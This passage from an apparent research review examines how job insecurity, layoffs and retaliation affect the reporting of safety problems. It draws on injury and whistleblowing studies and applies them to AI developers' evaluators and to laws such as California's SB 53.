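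Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had actually made. But the study shows why a manager should not assume that a fall in reported errors after a layoff is good news.

Edmondson later studied *psychological safety*, the belief that a person can raise a problem or admit a mistake without damaging their standing or career. Job insecurity may weaken this belief. Jeong, Kim and Lee (2023), in *The effect of job insecurity on knowledge hiding behavior*, tested the idea on 365 South Korean employees, 71% of them office workers. They measured job insecurity first, psychological safety four weeks later and *knowledge hiding* five weeks after that. Knowledge hiding means deliberately withholding information a colleague has requested, for example by pretending it can't be found. Supervisors rated the employees' knowledge hiding, so an employee's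 low mood could not distort all the answers.

Employees who felt less secure in their jobs also felt less psychologically safe (a correlation of −0.26), and their supervisors rated them as hiding more knowledge (0.23). In the statistical model, lower psychological safety accounted for about a quarter of the link between insecurity and hiding knowledge. The rest may come from a wish to be the only person who knows how a system works, and therefore harder to lay off. The link between insecurity and psychological safety was weaker among employees who thought their supervisor put staff's interests first.

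The gaps between surveys help to rule out passing moods as an explanation, but Jeong and colleagues didn't adjust for how psychologically safe people felt at the start or how much they were already hiding. Supervisors may also fail to notice successful hiding. An employee who refuses to help a rival wouldn't necessarily conceal a danger. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier research linking insecurity to less *voice* (speaking up with ideas or concerns), which is closer to safety reporting.

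Withheld knowledge could still matter for safety at an AI developer. If an engineer knows that a test gives false results under certain settings but doesn't tell colleagues, one of them may reach the wrong conclusion while following every written rule.

### Silence without fear

Workers who stay silent often give reasons unrelated to job security. Moore and colleagues surveyed 135 American plumbers and pipefitters, 36 of whom admitted that they had at some time failed to report an injury. Of those 36, 72% said that the injury was small and 47% that pain was a natural part of the work. Fear of losing work was less common, but 25% worried that contractors would not hire them again and 22% that they would lose their current job. Only 8% expected managers to retaliate. These percentages are rough because only 22% of the workers who received the questionnaire returned it.

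Park and Yoon's survey is closer to the technology industry. It covered a large South Korean maker of semiconductors and displays, with some of the best-paid and most educated employees in the country. Although 55% of respondents had felt muscle or joint pain during the past year, the company had received no reports of work-related cases since 2016. The 573 people who explained why they had not reported their symptoms could choose several reasons:

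| Reason for not reporting | People who gave it |
|---|---|
| The symptoms were mild and soon passed | 394 |
| They didn't want to make it a big deal for their department and supervisors | 305 |
| They didn't know what to report or how | 151 |
| They felt some kind of pressure | 132 |
| They didn't want to burden colleagues | 112 |
| They thought reporting was of no use | 99 |
| They had never seen anybody report | 95 |
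| They worried about disadvantages later | 52 |

Nearly twice as many people thought reporting was useless as worried about what it might do to their future. Fear may still matter, because "pressure" could include fear and employees answered through the company's own intranet. Only 11.7% of those invited took part. More than half of the 573 employees were reluctant to cause trouble for their department, which could keep people silent even if their jobs were secure.

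People in high-status jobs also leave injuries unreported. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness. The range is wide partly because some studies asked about telling a manager and others about claiming compensation. In one study, 51% of surgeons in training had failed to report a needlestick injury, which can transmit serious infections. Across the studies, workers' reasons included fear, the time a report takes, not knowing the procedure and distrust of what would happen next.

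*Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting? (2013)* tested another possible cause of underreporting, the pressure to produce. Because this pressure often accompanies layoffs, researchers who don't measure it may attribute underreporting to job insecurity when tight schedules are the cause. Workers also fail to report some errors because they never notice them. Lee and colleagues surveyed 176 American workers and found that production pressure was associated with more lapses of attention and memory, especially where colleagues worried about losing valued parts of their jobs.

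### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation has tried to reduce the personal risk of reporting. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

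The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, started a safety reporting programme in 1975, but pilots and air traffic controllers were wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over their licences, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts can call the person who filed a report to ask questions before removing names and other identifying details. They warn the responsible organisations about urgent hazards and publish lessons from the reports.

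The regulator also promises not to fine people or suspend their licences for a violation that they report within ten days. Among other conditions, the violation must have been unintentional, and the promise doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Confidentiality reduces the risk of exposure, and the promise limits the punishment if the regulator learns of the violation another way. Publishing the lessons may also weaken the belief that reporting is useless, because pilots can see that somebody read the reports.

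The system has collected more than two million reports, so people in a strictly regulated profession will describe their own mistakes under these conditions. Its effect on accidents is much harder to establish. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and there was no comparable group of pilots without the system. The reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to send them.

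The regulator's promise doesn't bind an airline, so a pilot who fears her employer has to rely mainly on NASA's confidentiality. That protection would be weaker inside an AI developer, because if only two people ran a test, their manager could easily guess who had reported a flaw in it.

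## Fear of being fired for raising a concern

A manager who guesses who reported a flaw can punish that person. Layoffs threaten quiet employees too, but they can also add to the fear of being singled out for speaking up. A manager who wants to get rid of a troublesome evaluator normally has to dismiss her individually and give a reason, but when the company is cutting a tenth of its staff, he only has to add her to the list.

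Employers can use job cuts to retaliate against employees who raise concerns. Orr & Reno's *Employers Beware* describes an employee of Amtrak, the American passenger railway, who raised concerns about a contractor that tested concrete for some of the railway's tunnel projects. Amtrak later told him that it was eliminating his position, and he lost his job when he couldn't find another one there. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, concluded in 2017 that this was retaliation and ordered Amtrak to reinstate him and pay him $892,551.

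An employee who is deciding whether to speak up faces a rough calculation. If $\Delta p$ is the amount by which speaking up raises her chance of losing her job, and $L$ is what the job is worth to her, then

$$\text{expected cost of speaking up} = \Delta p \times L.$$

Suppose a team of ten has to lose one member. If the manager chose at random, each person would have a 10% chance of being dismissed. If a complaint raises one member's chance to 40%, $\Delta p$ is 30 percentage points. In a year without layoffs, the manager might hesitate to dismiss anyone, and $\Delta p$ might be only five points. A layoff can also raise $L$, because the member who complained would be looking for work at the same time as other laid-off colleagues.

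Changes in law are a better test than surveys of how the threat of being fired affects safety. A court ruling or an increase in unemployment benefits changes either the added risk of being fired for raising a concern ($\Delta p$) or the loss from being fired ($L$). It does so for every employer in a state at once, for reasons mostly unrelated to safety at any one firm. The strongest causal evidence on job loss and safety is therefore about retaliation rather than layoffs.

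### What whistleblowers lose

*How Costly is Whistleblowing?* (Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos) traced up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the US government. In more than a third of cases, employees said in their lawsuits that the firm had fired them. About 16% said it had harassed them, and about 10% said it had threatened them. Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. Whistleblowers had incomes 7.3% to 8.6% lower than similar colleagues at the same firms one, five and ten years after suing. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the cost, and managers lost little.

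The retaliation figures probably overstate the risk for a typical employee who raises a concern, because people whose employer listened to them had less reason to sue. The income figures are approximate, since the researchers apparently inferred income from each person's neighbourhood. The average whistleblower found a new job within about a year. Of those whose careers the researchers could follow online, 52% found a job at least as good as their old one. That sample had only 89 people, and successful people may be more likely to keep an online profile.

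### When courts barred retaliatory firing

Most American workers are employed "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A 1970 federal law gave workers the right to complain to OSHA about hazards, but an employer who fired someone for complaining faced no fine. Injured workers could also claim workers' compensation, the insurance that employers must carry. Claims usually raise the employer's premiums, so an employer could save money by frightening workers out of filing claims.

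State courts gradually changed this. In 1959 a California court protected an employee who had refused to commit perjury, creating the *public policy exception* to at-will employment. Courts extended the exception to compensation claims in 1973 and to whistleblowing in 1981. Fifteen states had adopted it by 1980, and 42 had by 1990. It had force because workers who sued could win punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer and can far exceed lost wages.

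Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, used this uneven spread as a natural experiment. Their method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in states that adopted the exception with the change over the same years in states that did not. Suppose injuries fall from 10 to 8 per 1,000 workers in an adopting state and from 10 to 9 in another. The method treats the fall of one that both states share as the general trend and attributes the rest to the exception. In its simplest form, the equation is

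$$\ln(\text{injury rate}_{st}) = \beta P_{st} + a_s + g_t + e_{st},$$

where $P_{st}$ is 1 if state $s$ has the exception in year $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The term $a_s$ absorbs lasting differences between states, such as a large mining industry, and $g_t$ absorbs national changes from year to year. The error term $e_{st}$ is whatever remains unexplained. The effect of the exception is $\beta$.

Johnson and colleagues measured serious injuries by counting the inspections that OSHA must carry out after a worker dies or an accident puts at least three in hospital. In the 2022 working version of the paper, they estimate $\beta$ at −0.137, which means 12.8% fewer injuries. Death counts from the National Safety Council, covering different years and a different mix of states, produced almost the same estimate, −0.133. These measures avoid much of the problem with under-reporting, because employers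 can't easily hide a death. If the exception made workers more willing to report injuries, that would also have raised the count.

The estimate that the exception explains 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 comes from a short calculation. The share of workers living in states with the exception rose by 45 percentage points, from 39% to 84%. Using a middling estimate of the effect, a 12.4% reduction, and the 41% national fall in the fatal injury rate, the exception's share is

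$$\frac{0.45 \times 12.4\%}{41\%} \approx 14\%.$$

The design assumes that injuries in adopting states would otherwise have followed the same path as elsewhere. That assumption might fail if a state's politics were turning in favour of workers, leading it to adopt the exception and improve safety in other ways at the same time. But judges can rule only when a suitable case reaches them, and earlier research found that neither economic nor political conditions predicted which states would adopt the exception or when. Injury trends in adopting states were also no different from those elsewhere before the rulings. Injuries fell mainly in the year after adoption and stayed lower for at least five years, with no matching drop in fatal accidents outside work.

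These checks make a real effect likely, though its size is less certain. When Johnson and colleagues allowed each state its own long-term trend and each region its own yearly changes, the estimate was −0.112 (standard error 0.062), which is close to the original figure but no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimate also combines protection for injury claims with protection for whistleblowing, so it can't show how much each contributed.

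The likely explanation is that employers expected unsafe conditions to cost them more and spent more on prevention. Data from OSHA's routine inspections give this some support. After a state adopted the exception, the violations that inspectors found outside construction were 13.5% less serious in the analysis with the most controls, but there was almost no change in the simplest analysis.

### When losing a job cost less

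The exception made retaliation less likely, whereas more generous unemployment benefits make it less painful. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in these benefits and counted the safety complaints that employees at each workplace filed with the regulator. Complaints, violations and penalties all increased where benefits rose. An increase in groundless complaints alone would not explain the rise in penalties.

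This design could mislead if benefits tend to rise when working conditions are getting worse. In a recession, for example, a state might extend unemployment benefits while struggling firms cut back on maintenance, and complaints would increase because there was more to complain about. An earlier version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, reports that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos ruled out an effect of benefits on misconduct itself. The effect on complaints was also strongest at firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. A general rise in hazards wouldn't easily produce that pattern.

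The earlier version also estimates that complaints would rise by 36.9% if a law eliminated the risk of being fired for whistleblowing. No state has such a law, so this figure is extrapolated far beyond the changes that were observed. Still, it suggests that many workers know about hazards and keep quiet because they can't afford to lose their pay.

Unemployment benefits replace only a small part of a senior engineer's salary, so raising them would hardly change her calculation. For her, $L$ may consist mostly of company shares she hasn't yet received or, if she is on a work visa, the right to stay in the country.

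### When complaining became more dangerous

Immigration enforcement made complaining riskier for some workers in the United States. In 2005, immigration agents posing as OSHA officials called construction workers at a North Carolina air base to a mandatory safety meeting and arrested those without papers. Complaints to OSHA later fell at workplaces in the state with many Hispanic employees and stayed roughly level elsewhere.

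One raid is weak evidence. In *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, Grittner and Johnson (2021) studied a much larger change, Secure Communities, a programme that passed the fingerprints of people arrested by local police to the immigration authorities. Counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013. Grittner and Johnson measured how complaints changed after a county joined in industries with many Hispanic workers, then subtracted the change in industries with few, to remove the effect of anything that affected the whole county, such as a new OSHA office. They then compared the result with counties that had not yet joined, to remove national changes in those industries.

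*Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, a 2020 draft, estimates that the programme cut complaints by at least 18% and raised serious injuries by at least 16% where all workers were Hispanic, relative to where none were. Few workplaces are at either extreme. If the effect is proportional, complaints would fall by about 5% in a workforce that is 30% Hispanic. The study is still the clearest evidence that silence itself leads to injuries, because complaints fell while injuries rose.

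The programme overlapped with a deep recession that may have hit industries with many Hispanic workers especially hard. Grittner and Johnson controlled for the recession's severity and found no sign that firms had replaced experienced Hispanic workers with newcomers. Inspectors also found more violations where the programme had more effect, so employers had probably let standards slip. According to the Economic Policy Institute, a 2024 version of the research found more minimum-wage violations among non-Hispanic workers too. If that is right, fear among some workers can worsen conditions for colleagues who are not at risk themselves.

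Deportation is far worse than dismissal, so these estimates can't be applied directly to engineers. But they show how employees' silence about safety concerns could be dangerous at a company where few accidents would reveal the problem.

### Protection for speaking in public

Employers can also punish critics by suing them. A company may sue even when it knows it will lose, because the cost of a defence is enough to silence most people. Many states have passed anti-SLAPP laws (named after "strategic lawsuits against public participation"), which let courts dismiss such cases early.

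*Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* (Bozos, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared workplaces belonging to the same company in states with and without these laws, which controls for differences between well-run and badly run companies. Injury rates fell in the states that adopted a law, and fell further where the law was stronger. A change in reporting is unlikely to explain the fall, since injuries should be harder to hide when workers can speak more freely.

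The comparison would be misleading if companies moved dangerous work out of the states that passed the laws, or if those states tightened safety rules at about the same time. It also doesn't isolate the effect of employees' fear, because anti-SLAPP laws protect neighbours, customers and campaigners too, and Bozos and colleagues found larger reductions where communities put more pressure on a company's reputation. Much of the public criticism of AI developers comes from former employees and outside researchers, so this broader protection may be useful there.

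### Rights that workers can actually use

State legislatures banned retaliation during the same decades as the courts, but their laws had weaker results. Johnson and colleagues found no effect from laws that protected compensation claims. Whistleblower laws were associated with 8.3% fewer injuries in the simplest comparison, but the estimate was less stable than the one for the court-made exception. Laws that allowed punitive damages reduced injuries more than those that didn't, so a ban may not protect anyone if the penalty for breaking it is small.

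Workers also seem to need help using their rights. In the fullest model, the court-made exception had almost no effect at workplaces without a union, and nearly all the improvement came from unionised ones. Unions explain the law to their members and help them file claims. Grittner and Johnson likewise found that immigration enforcement had no effect on complaints or injuries at unionised workplaces, where a union could help workers complain anonymously.

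People also stay silent because they doubt that anyone will act. OSHA publishes press releases about violations whose fines exceed a set threshold. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) compares areas with a fine above that threshold to areas with a fine below it. After a press release, tips from nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15% for roughly six months. The increase was concentrated in states with high union membership, so publicity may do little where workers still fear retaliation. The paper, a preliminary draft, also reports 191 fewer injuries, but its percentage figure implies about two fewer, so the size of that benefit is unclear.

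Few people at AI developers belong to a union. Many can afford a lawyer, which may partly make up for the lack of a union, but a lawyer can help only if the law covers the concern.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-known attempt to silence AI staff applied to people who were leaving and could no longer be fired. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign.

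Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. Within days, OpenAI dropped the clause against criticising the company from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

The company may never have carried out the threat, but a person deciding whether to sign couldn't know that. The agreement attached a very large $L$ to speaking out after employment ended, when the fear of dismissal would otherwise have gone. It also affected current staff and the public, who lost the chance to hear why experienced employees had left.

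### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the first American law that specifically protects AI employees who report catastrophic risks. The state's older whistleblower law covers reports that an employer has broken a law, so it is of limited use when a dangerous model may not break any. SB 53 extends the protection to reports of some dangers that are not illegal.

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify. More companies will qualify as they train larger models, but the law does not cover a company that builds a dangerous model using fewer operations.

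The rules depend on what the employee reports:

| Concern | Who has protection | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The danger must be specific and substantial, and come from a single incident |
| A violation of SB 53 or another law | All employees, under SB 53 and the older law together | The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred |
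| A flawed test or rushed release that breaks no law and poses no catastrophic risk | Nobody | Neither law covers it |

In the definitions published by FindLaw, a catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. LawAI points out that New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

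Suppose an evaluator finds that a test for biological-weapons knowledge has been giving false reassurance. She is probably a covered employee under SB 53, but it is less clear whether she is protected, because a broken test shows that nobody knows how dangerous the model is but doesn't show a specific danger. Her case is stronger if her employer is a large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, and has promised in its published safety framework to run a working test. SB 53 requires large developers to follow these frameworks and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, so she could report a violation.

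SB 53 protects disclosures to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or independent evaluators, or create a right to criticise the company in public. The law bars developers from using contracts to block protected disclosures, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general. But its definition of a covered employee doesn't mention people who have already left.

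Another large gap is that the law does not protect contractors, who often carry out evaluations or attack models to find weaknesses. An early version of the bill included them, but according to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers removed them before it passed. A company that replaces laid-off evaluators with contractors would therefore also reduce the number of people the law protects.

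SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for these concerns. They must tell the person who made the report what they are doing about it each month, and update directors and officers each quarter. These updates partly address the belief that nobody will act. The promise of anonymity is less convincing, since 59% of people in a survey that Heese and Leonelli cite expected an employer to learn who had made an anonymous report. Anyone in the covered group can use the channel if they report in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. SB 53 may therefore not protect an employee who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion and whose name leaks.

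The rules of proof help an employee who sues. Under the text published by FindLaw, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This could matter in a layoff, when the company can cite its budget, or in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals. A court can also order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees.

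The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, too little to deter a company with revenue above $500 million. This is worrying given Johnson and colleagues' results on weak laws. But a dismissed evaluator may be able to use the other remedies that SB 53 leaves in place, as well as the public policy exception, which California's courts were the first to adopt and which allows punitive damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the law for lacking a proper time limit for claims and a full set of remedies, which leaves an employee less certain of what she could win when she decides whether to raise a concern.

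### The proposed federal law and the EU's rules

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover employees and contractors throughout the United States. It would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. A worker could win reinstatement and double back pay, and an employer couldn't make her sign these rights away. Like SB 53, the bill would protect reports to superiors and the authorities, but not to the press.

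The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. LawAI notes that it also extends to family members, which would be valuable in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It puts the burden on the employer to justify a dismissal. It protects people who go public only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

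The European rules still protect a report only if it concerns a suspected breach of EU law, so an evaluator who fears a danger that no rule addresses has weaker protection than the proposed American law would give her. The directive also takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, so a researcher employed in San Francisco may be unable to rely on it, even if her company sells the model in Europe.

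## Accident rates after layoffs and in hard times

Officially recorded injuries usually fall in recessions and rise in booms, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of losing a job made workers break rules and keep quiet about hazards. In Canada, Finland and Sweden, unemployment climbed in the early 1990s while the recorded accident rate dropped sharply. In Ireland, unemployment fell from the mid-1990s and recorded accidents rose.

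Recessions may make work safer. Firms with fewer orders need less overtime and hire fewer beginners, and dangerous industries such as construction often shrink the most. But accident records would look the same if workers had just as many accidents and reported fewer.

### Minor accidents and deaths

Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, tried to tell these explanations apart by comparing non-fatal accidents with deaths. A worker can leave a strained back unreported, but a death is hard to conceal. If recessions make work safer, both non-fatal accidents and deaths should become rarer, but if recessions only discourage reporting, recorded non-fatal accidents should fall while deaths stay level.

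Their model describes a worker who has just had an accident. Reporting it brings compensation, such as paid days off, but also marks him as someone to let go when the firm next sheds staff. He reports it only if

$$\gamma(\alpha) \geq V_E - V_A,$$

where $\gamma(\alpha)$ is the compensation for an accident of severity $\alpha$, $V_E$ is the value of his job while his record is clean, and $V_A$ is its value once he has reported an accident. High unemployment widens the gap between $V_E$ and $V_A$, because a dismissed worker would take longer to find another job. He therefore stops reporting the milder accidents first. The model doesn't require firms to behave this way, only that workers believe they do.

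Boone and van Ours tested the idea on 314 yearly observations from 16 rich countries between 1975 and 2001. They controlled for lasting differences between countries, changes common to all of them, and each country's long-term trend. A 1% rise in the unemployment rate went with a 0.32% fall in recorded non-fatal accidents (an elasticity of −0.32). If unemployment doubled, from 4% to 8% for example, recorded non-fatal accidents would fall by about 20%. The elasticity for deaths was −0.03, which implies a fall of only 2% for the same doubling and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

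The pattern was also stronger in countries with low unemployment benefits, where losing a job hurts more. This favours the reporting explanation, because benefits have no obvious effect on how dangerous a factory is. It fits Heese and Pérez-Cavazos' finding that American workers complained more about hazards when benefits rose.

But minor and fatal accidents can have different causes. A slower production line might prevent many strained wrists without preventing any falls from scaffolding, and then a real improvement in safety would look like under-reporting. Evidence on individual workers makes the under-reporting explanation more convincing. *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) used Austrian records that link workers to their employers, and found that workers who had reported an accident were more likely to be fired later, and that workers reported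 fewer moderate accidents when dismissals at their firm seemed likely. Some of the fired workers may have lost their jobs because their injuries left them less able to work, but colleagues who saw them fired would still have had reason not to report their own accidents.

### Less work, fewer beginners and closed sites

Boone and van Ours also looked for signs that recessions make work safer. They checked whether accident rates followed hours worked, as they should have if long hours caused the extra accidents in booms. The rates didn't follow hours in the main data, but longer hours did go with more non-fatal accidents in a smaller set of European figures collected to a common standard. Unemployment had much the same effect in both sets. Yearly hours are a crude measure of workload, because they miss changes in how fast people work.

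Inexperience makes accidents more likely. In the European Union in 1998, people who had been in their jobs for less than two years had 1.2 to 1.3 times the average worker's risk of an accident. But having fewer beginners can explain only a small fall in the accident rate during a recession. If beginners had 1.25 times the average risk before the recession, and their share of the workforce then fell from 25% to 15%, the accident rate would fall by only about 3%, assuming nobody's own risk changed. In the data from the 16 countries, changes in employment had no detectable effect on non-fatal accidents or deaths.

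Closing dangerous workplaces can have a much larger effect on an average injury rate. If a company has 100 foundry workers, who suffer ten injuries a year, and 100 warehouse workers, who suffer two, its injury rate is six per 100 workers. Closing the foundry lowers the rate to two, although the warehouse is no safer. The same thing may have happened nationally when China closed its outdated coal mines.

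Boone and van Ours found that countries had fewer workplace deaths when manufacturing and construction employed a smaller share of workers. That share made no difference to non-fatal accidents once they accounted for unemployment. They concluded that deaths follow real changes in danger, while changes in recorded minor injuries mostly reflect changes in reporting.

### How much harm a falling record can hide

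In an invented example, workers at a firm report 50% of 100 injuries in the year before a layoff and 35% of 120 in the year after. Recorded injuries fall by 16%, from 50 to 42, while actual injuries rise by 20%. With 120 injuries, the recorded number would fall at any reporting rate below about 42%. Studies that measure under-reporting have found differences in reporting rates between workplaces that are larger than the drop in this example.

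Counting only deaths avoids most of this problem, but deaths are so rare that an increase is hard to detect. Suppose the same firm has one death a year on average, and the average rises to 1.2 after the layoff. A researcher would need about 430 such firms, each observed for a year before and a year after, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No study of a single company could detect it. The problem is worse for AI developers, which may have no past disasters to count.

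### Deaths in Saskatchewan

One study did find more deaths when unemployment rose. Essien, Trask and Feng (2022), in *Higher unemployment and higher work-related traumatic fatality*, examined 220 deaths from workplace accidents between 2007 and 2018 in Saskatchewan, a Canadian province that depends on farming, mining and oil. The risk of death increased as the previous quarter's unemployment rate rose from 4% to 6%, but the estimates became unstable above 6%.

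Essien and colleagues suggest that workers who fear for their jobs are less willing to point out hazards or to use their right under Canadian law to refuse unsafe work. Employers short of money may also give safety duties to a generalist with little time or training for them. Both explanations fit the evidence on silence and lost capacity, but the researchers had no data on what workers said or what employers spent.

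The result is fragile. The province averaged fewer than five deaths a quarter, and the data cover only 48 quarters. Essien and colleagues tried several delays between unemployment and deaths and kept the one that fitted best. They also used a flexible curve, with the equivalent of about nine parameters, which can easily fit coincidences in so short a series. The province also depends on commodity prices, so a slump may change which jobs people do as well as how many have one. The 16-country study deserves more weight, but both sets of results count against the idea that recessions protect workers' lives.

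### Injuries before and after layoffs

National unemployment is only an indirect measure of layoffs at individual companies. The most direct evidence comes from 30 American plants that employed 15,502 workers between 2003 and 2013. Researchers defined a layoff as a cut of at least 20% in a plant's hourly workforce, and found seven. They compared injuries during each layoff with those in the same three months of the previous year, and used the other plants to adjust for the general trend. Injuries fell by about six per 1,000 workers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the data are compatible with no change.

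This is evidence against a large, immediate rise in recorded injuries. It is much weaker evidence against slower harm, because unmaintained machines may take longer than three months to fail. The plants may also have had fewer orders when they cut staff, and so fewer dangerous tasks to do. If frightened workers also reported fewer of their injuries, the recorded number could have fallen without any change in safety.

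Essien and colleagues cite research on ship crews whose jobs became less secure during a slump in the oil and gas industry. The slump affected the crews' motivation to follow safety rules only temporarily, and the researchers found no overall change in safety.

A much larger body of research seems to point the other way. In *Overstretched and unreciprocated commitment*, Quinlan and Bohle (2009) reviewed two decades of international studies on how downsizing, restructuring and job insecurity affect workers' health and safety. Of the 86 studies left after they excluded weak ones, 73 (85%) found worse outcomes and the other 13 did not find clear harm. According to OSHwiki's *Job Insecurity*, 25 of the 86 followed people or workplaces over time.

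Chance is unlikely to explain such a lopsided count, though journals may have been more willing to publish studies that found harm. But "health and safety" includes stress and illness, and Essien and colleagues report that only five of the 86 studies measured injuries and none measured deaths. They also misquote the 85% as 73%, apparently confusing it with the number of studies, so their other counts may need checking. The review is therefore strong evidence that downsizing and insecurity harm workers' health, but it provides little evidence about accidents.

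The more recent *Why downsizing may increase sickness absence* (Grønstad and Bernstrøm, 2025) followed 19,173 employees of a Norwegian hospital organisation and found more short-term sick leave in units that had cut staff. Extra absence could make an understaffed unit more dangerous, but this study did not measure accidents either.

### Companies short of money

A firm that lays people off is often in financial trouble, which may itself make accidents more likely. Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. A manager who cancels a training course sees the saving that month but may never know which accident the course would have prevented.

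Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury logs from American workplaces to the financial accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for the years 2002 to 2009. Their main comparison used workplaces that appeared in the data more than once, so they could compare each workplace with itself in different years. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. The average workplace had 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year, so a 5.6% increase is less than one extra injury a year.

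Debt predicted later injuries, but injuries did not predict later debt, which makes it unlikely that accidents caused the borrowing. A hidden change at the company could still have caused both. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

| Event | Companies affected | Estimated fall in injuries if cash flow rose by one standard deviation |
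|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% |
| The credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% |
| Swings in the oil price | Oil producers, counting only their non-oil workplaces | 8.4% |

The crisis reduced cash flow, and injuries rose. This comparison was also the least reliable of the three, because injuries at the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends. The oil result depends on only 19 affected companies. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces within the same industry, the estimate for the tax break stayed the same size but was no longer statistically significant in their standard model. Each result would be easy to doubt alone, but they are more persuasive together, because the events affected mostly different companies and a single hidden cause would have to explain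 all three.

Under-reporting probably doesn't explain the results either. If workers at struggling companies hide injuries to protect their jobs, the records understate the harm caused by a lack of money.

Lenders can add to the pressure to cut costs. Loan agreements usually set financial conditions, called covenants, and a company that breaks one gives its lenders more say over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links the cost-cutting that follows to more injuries and illnesses among rank-and-file employees.

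These studies make it harder to blame layoffs for the accidents that follow them, since a company in debt may also be postponing repairs. But if the company saves money by laying off the people who inspect and train, its lack of money makes work less safe through the layoffs. Cohn and Wardlaw's data can't show how much of the effect came from lost staff.

### Pressure to reach a profit target

Companies with plenty of money can also neglect safety if investors expect a certain profit. Stock analysts forecast each company's earnings, and if a company falls even slightly short, its share price may drop sharply. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or just beat the forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, since a company that only just succeeds is more likely to have strained to do so.

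About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that narrowly met financial benchmarks, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. That is a difference of about 12%, or between 5% and 15% after allowing for other characteristics of the companies.

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (Caskey and Ozel, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes two likely causes of the higher injury rates at companies that narrowly met earnings forecasts. Injury rates at these companies were higher where managers had cut optional spending, which can include training and oversight. They were also higher where each employee produced more, which suggests that people were working faster or longer. The difference was smaller in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in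 compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers seem to overlook safety less when an accident would have consequences for them that they can see.

The study doesn't isolate layoffs, and companies that narrowly reach their targets may differ from others in ways the controls miss. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, and managers there talk about safety more often when they present their results. Analysts may improve safety by asking questions, but they may also harm it by setting targets that managers feel they must reach.

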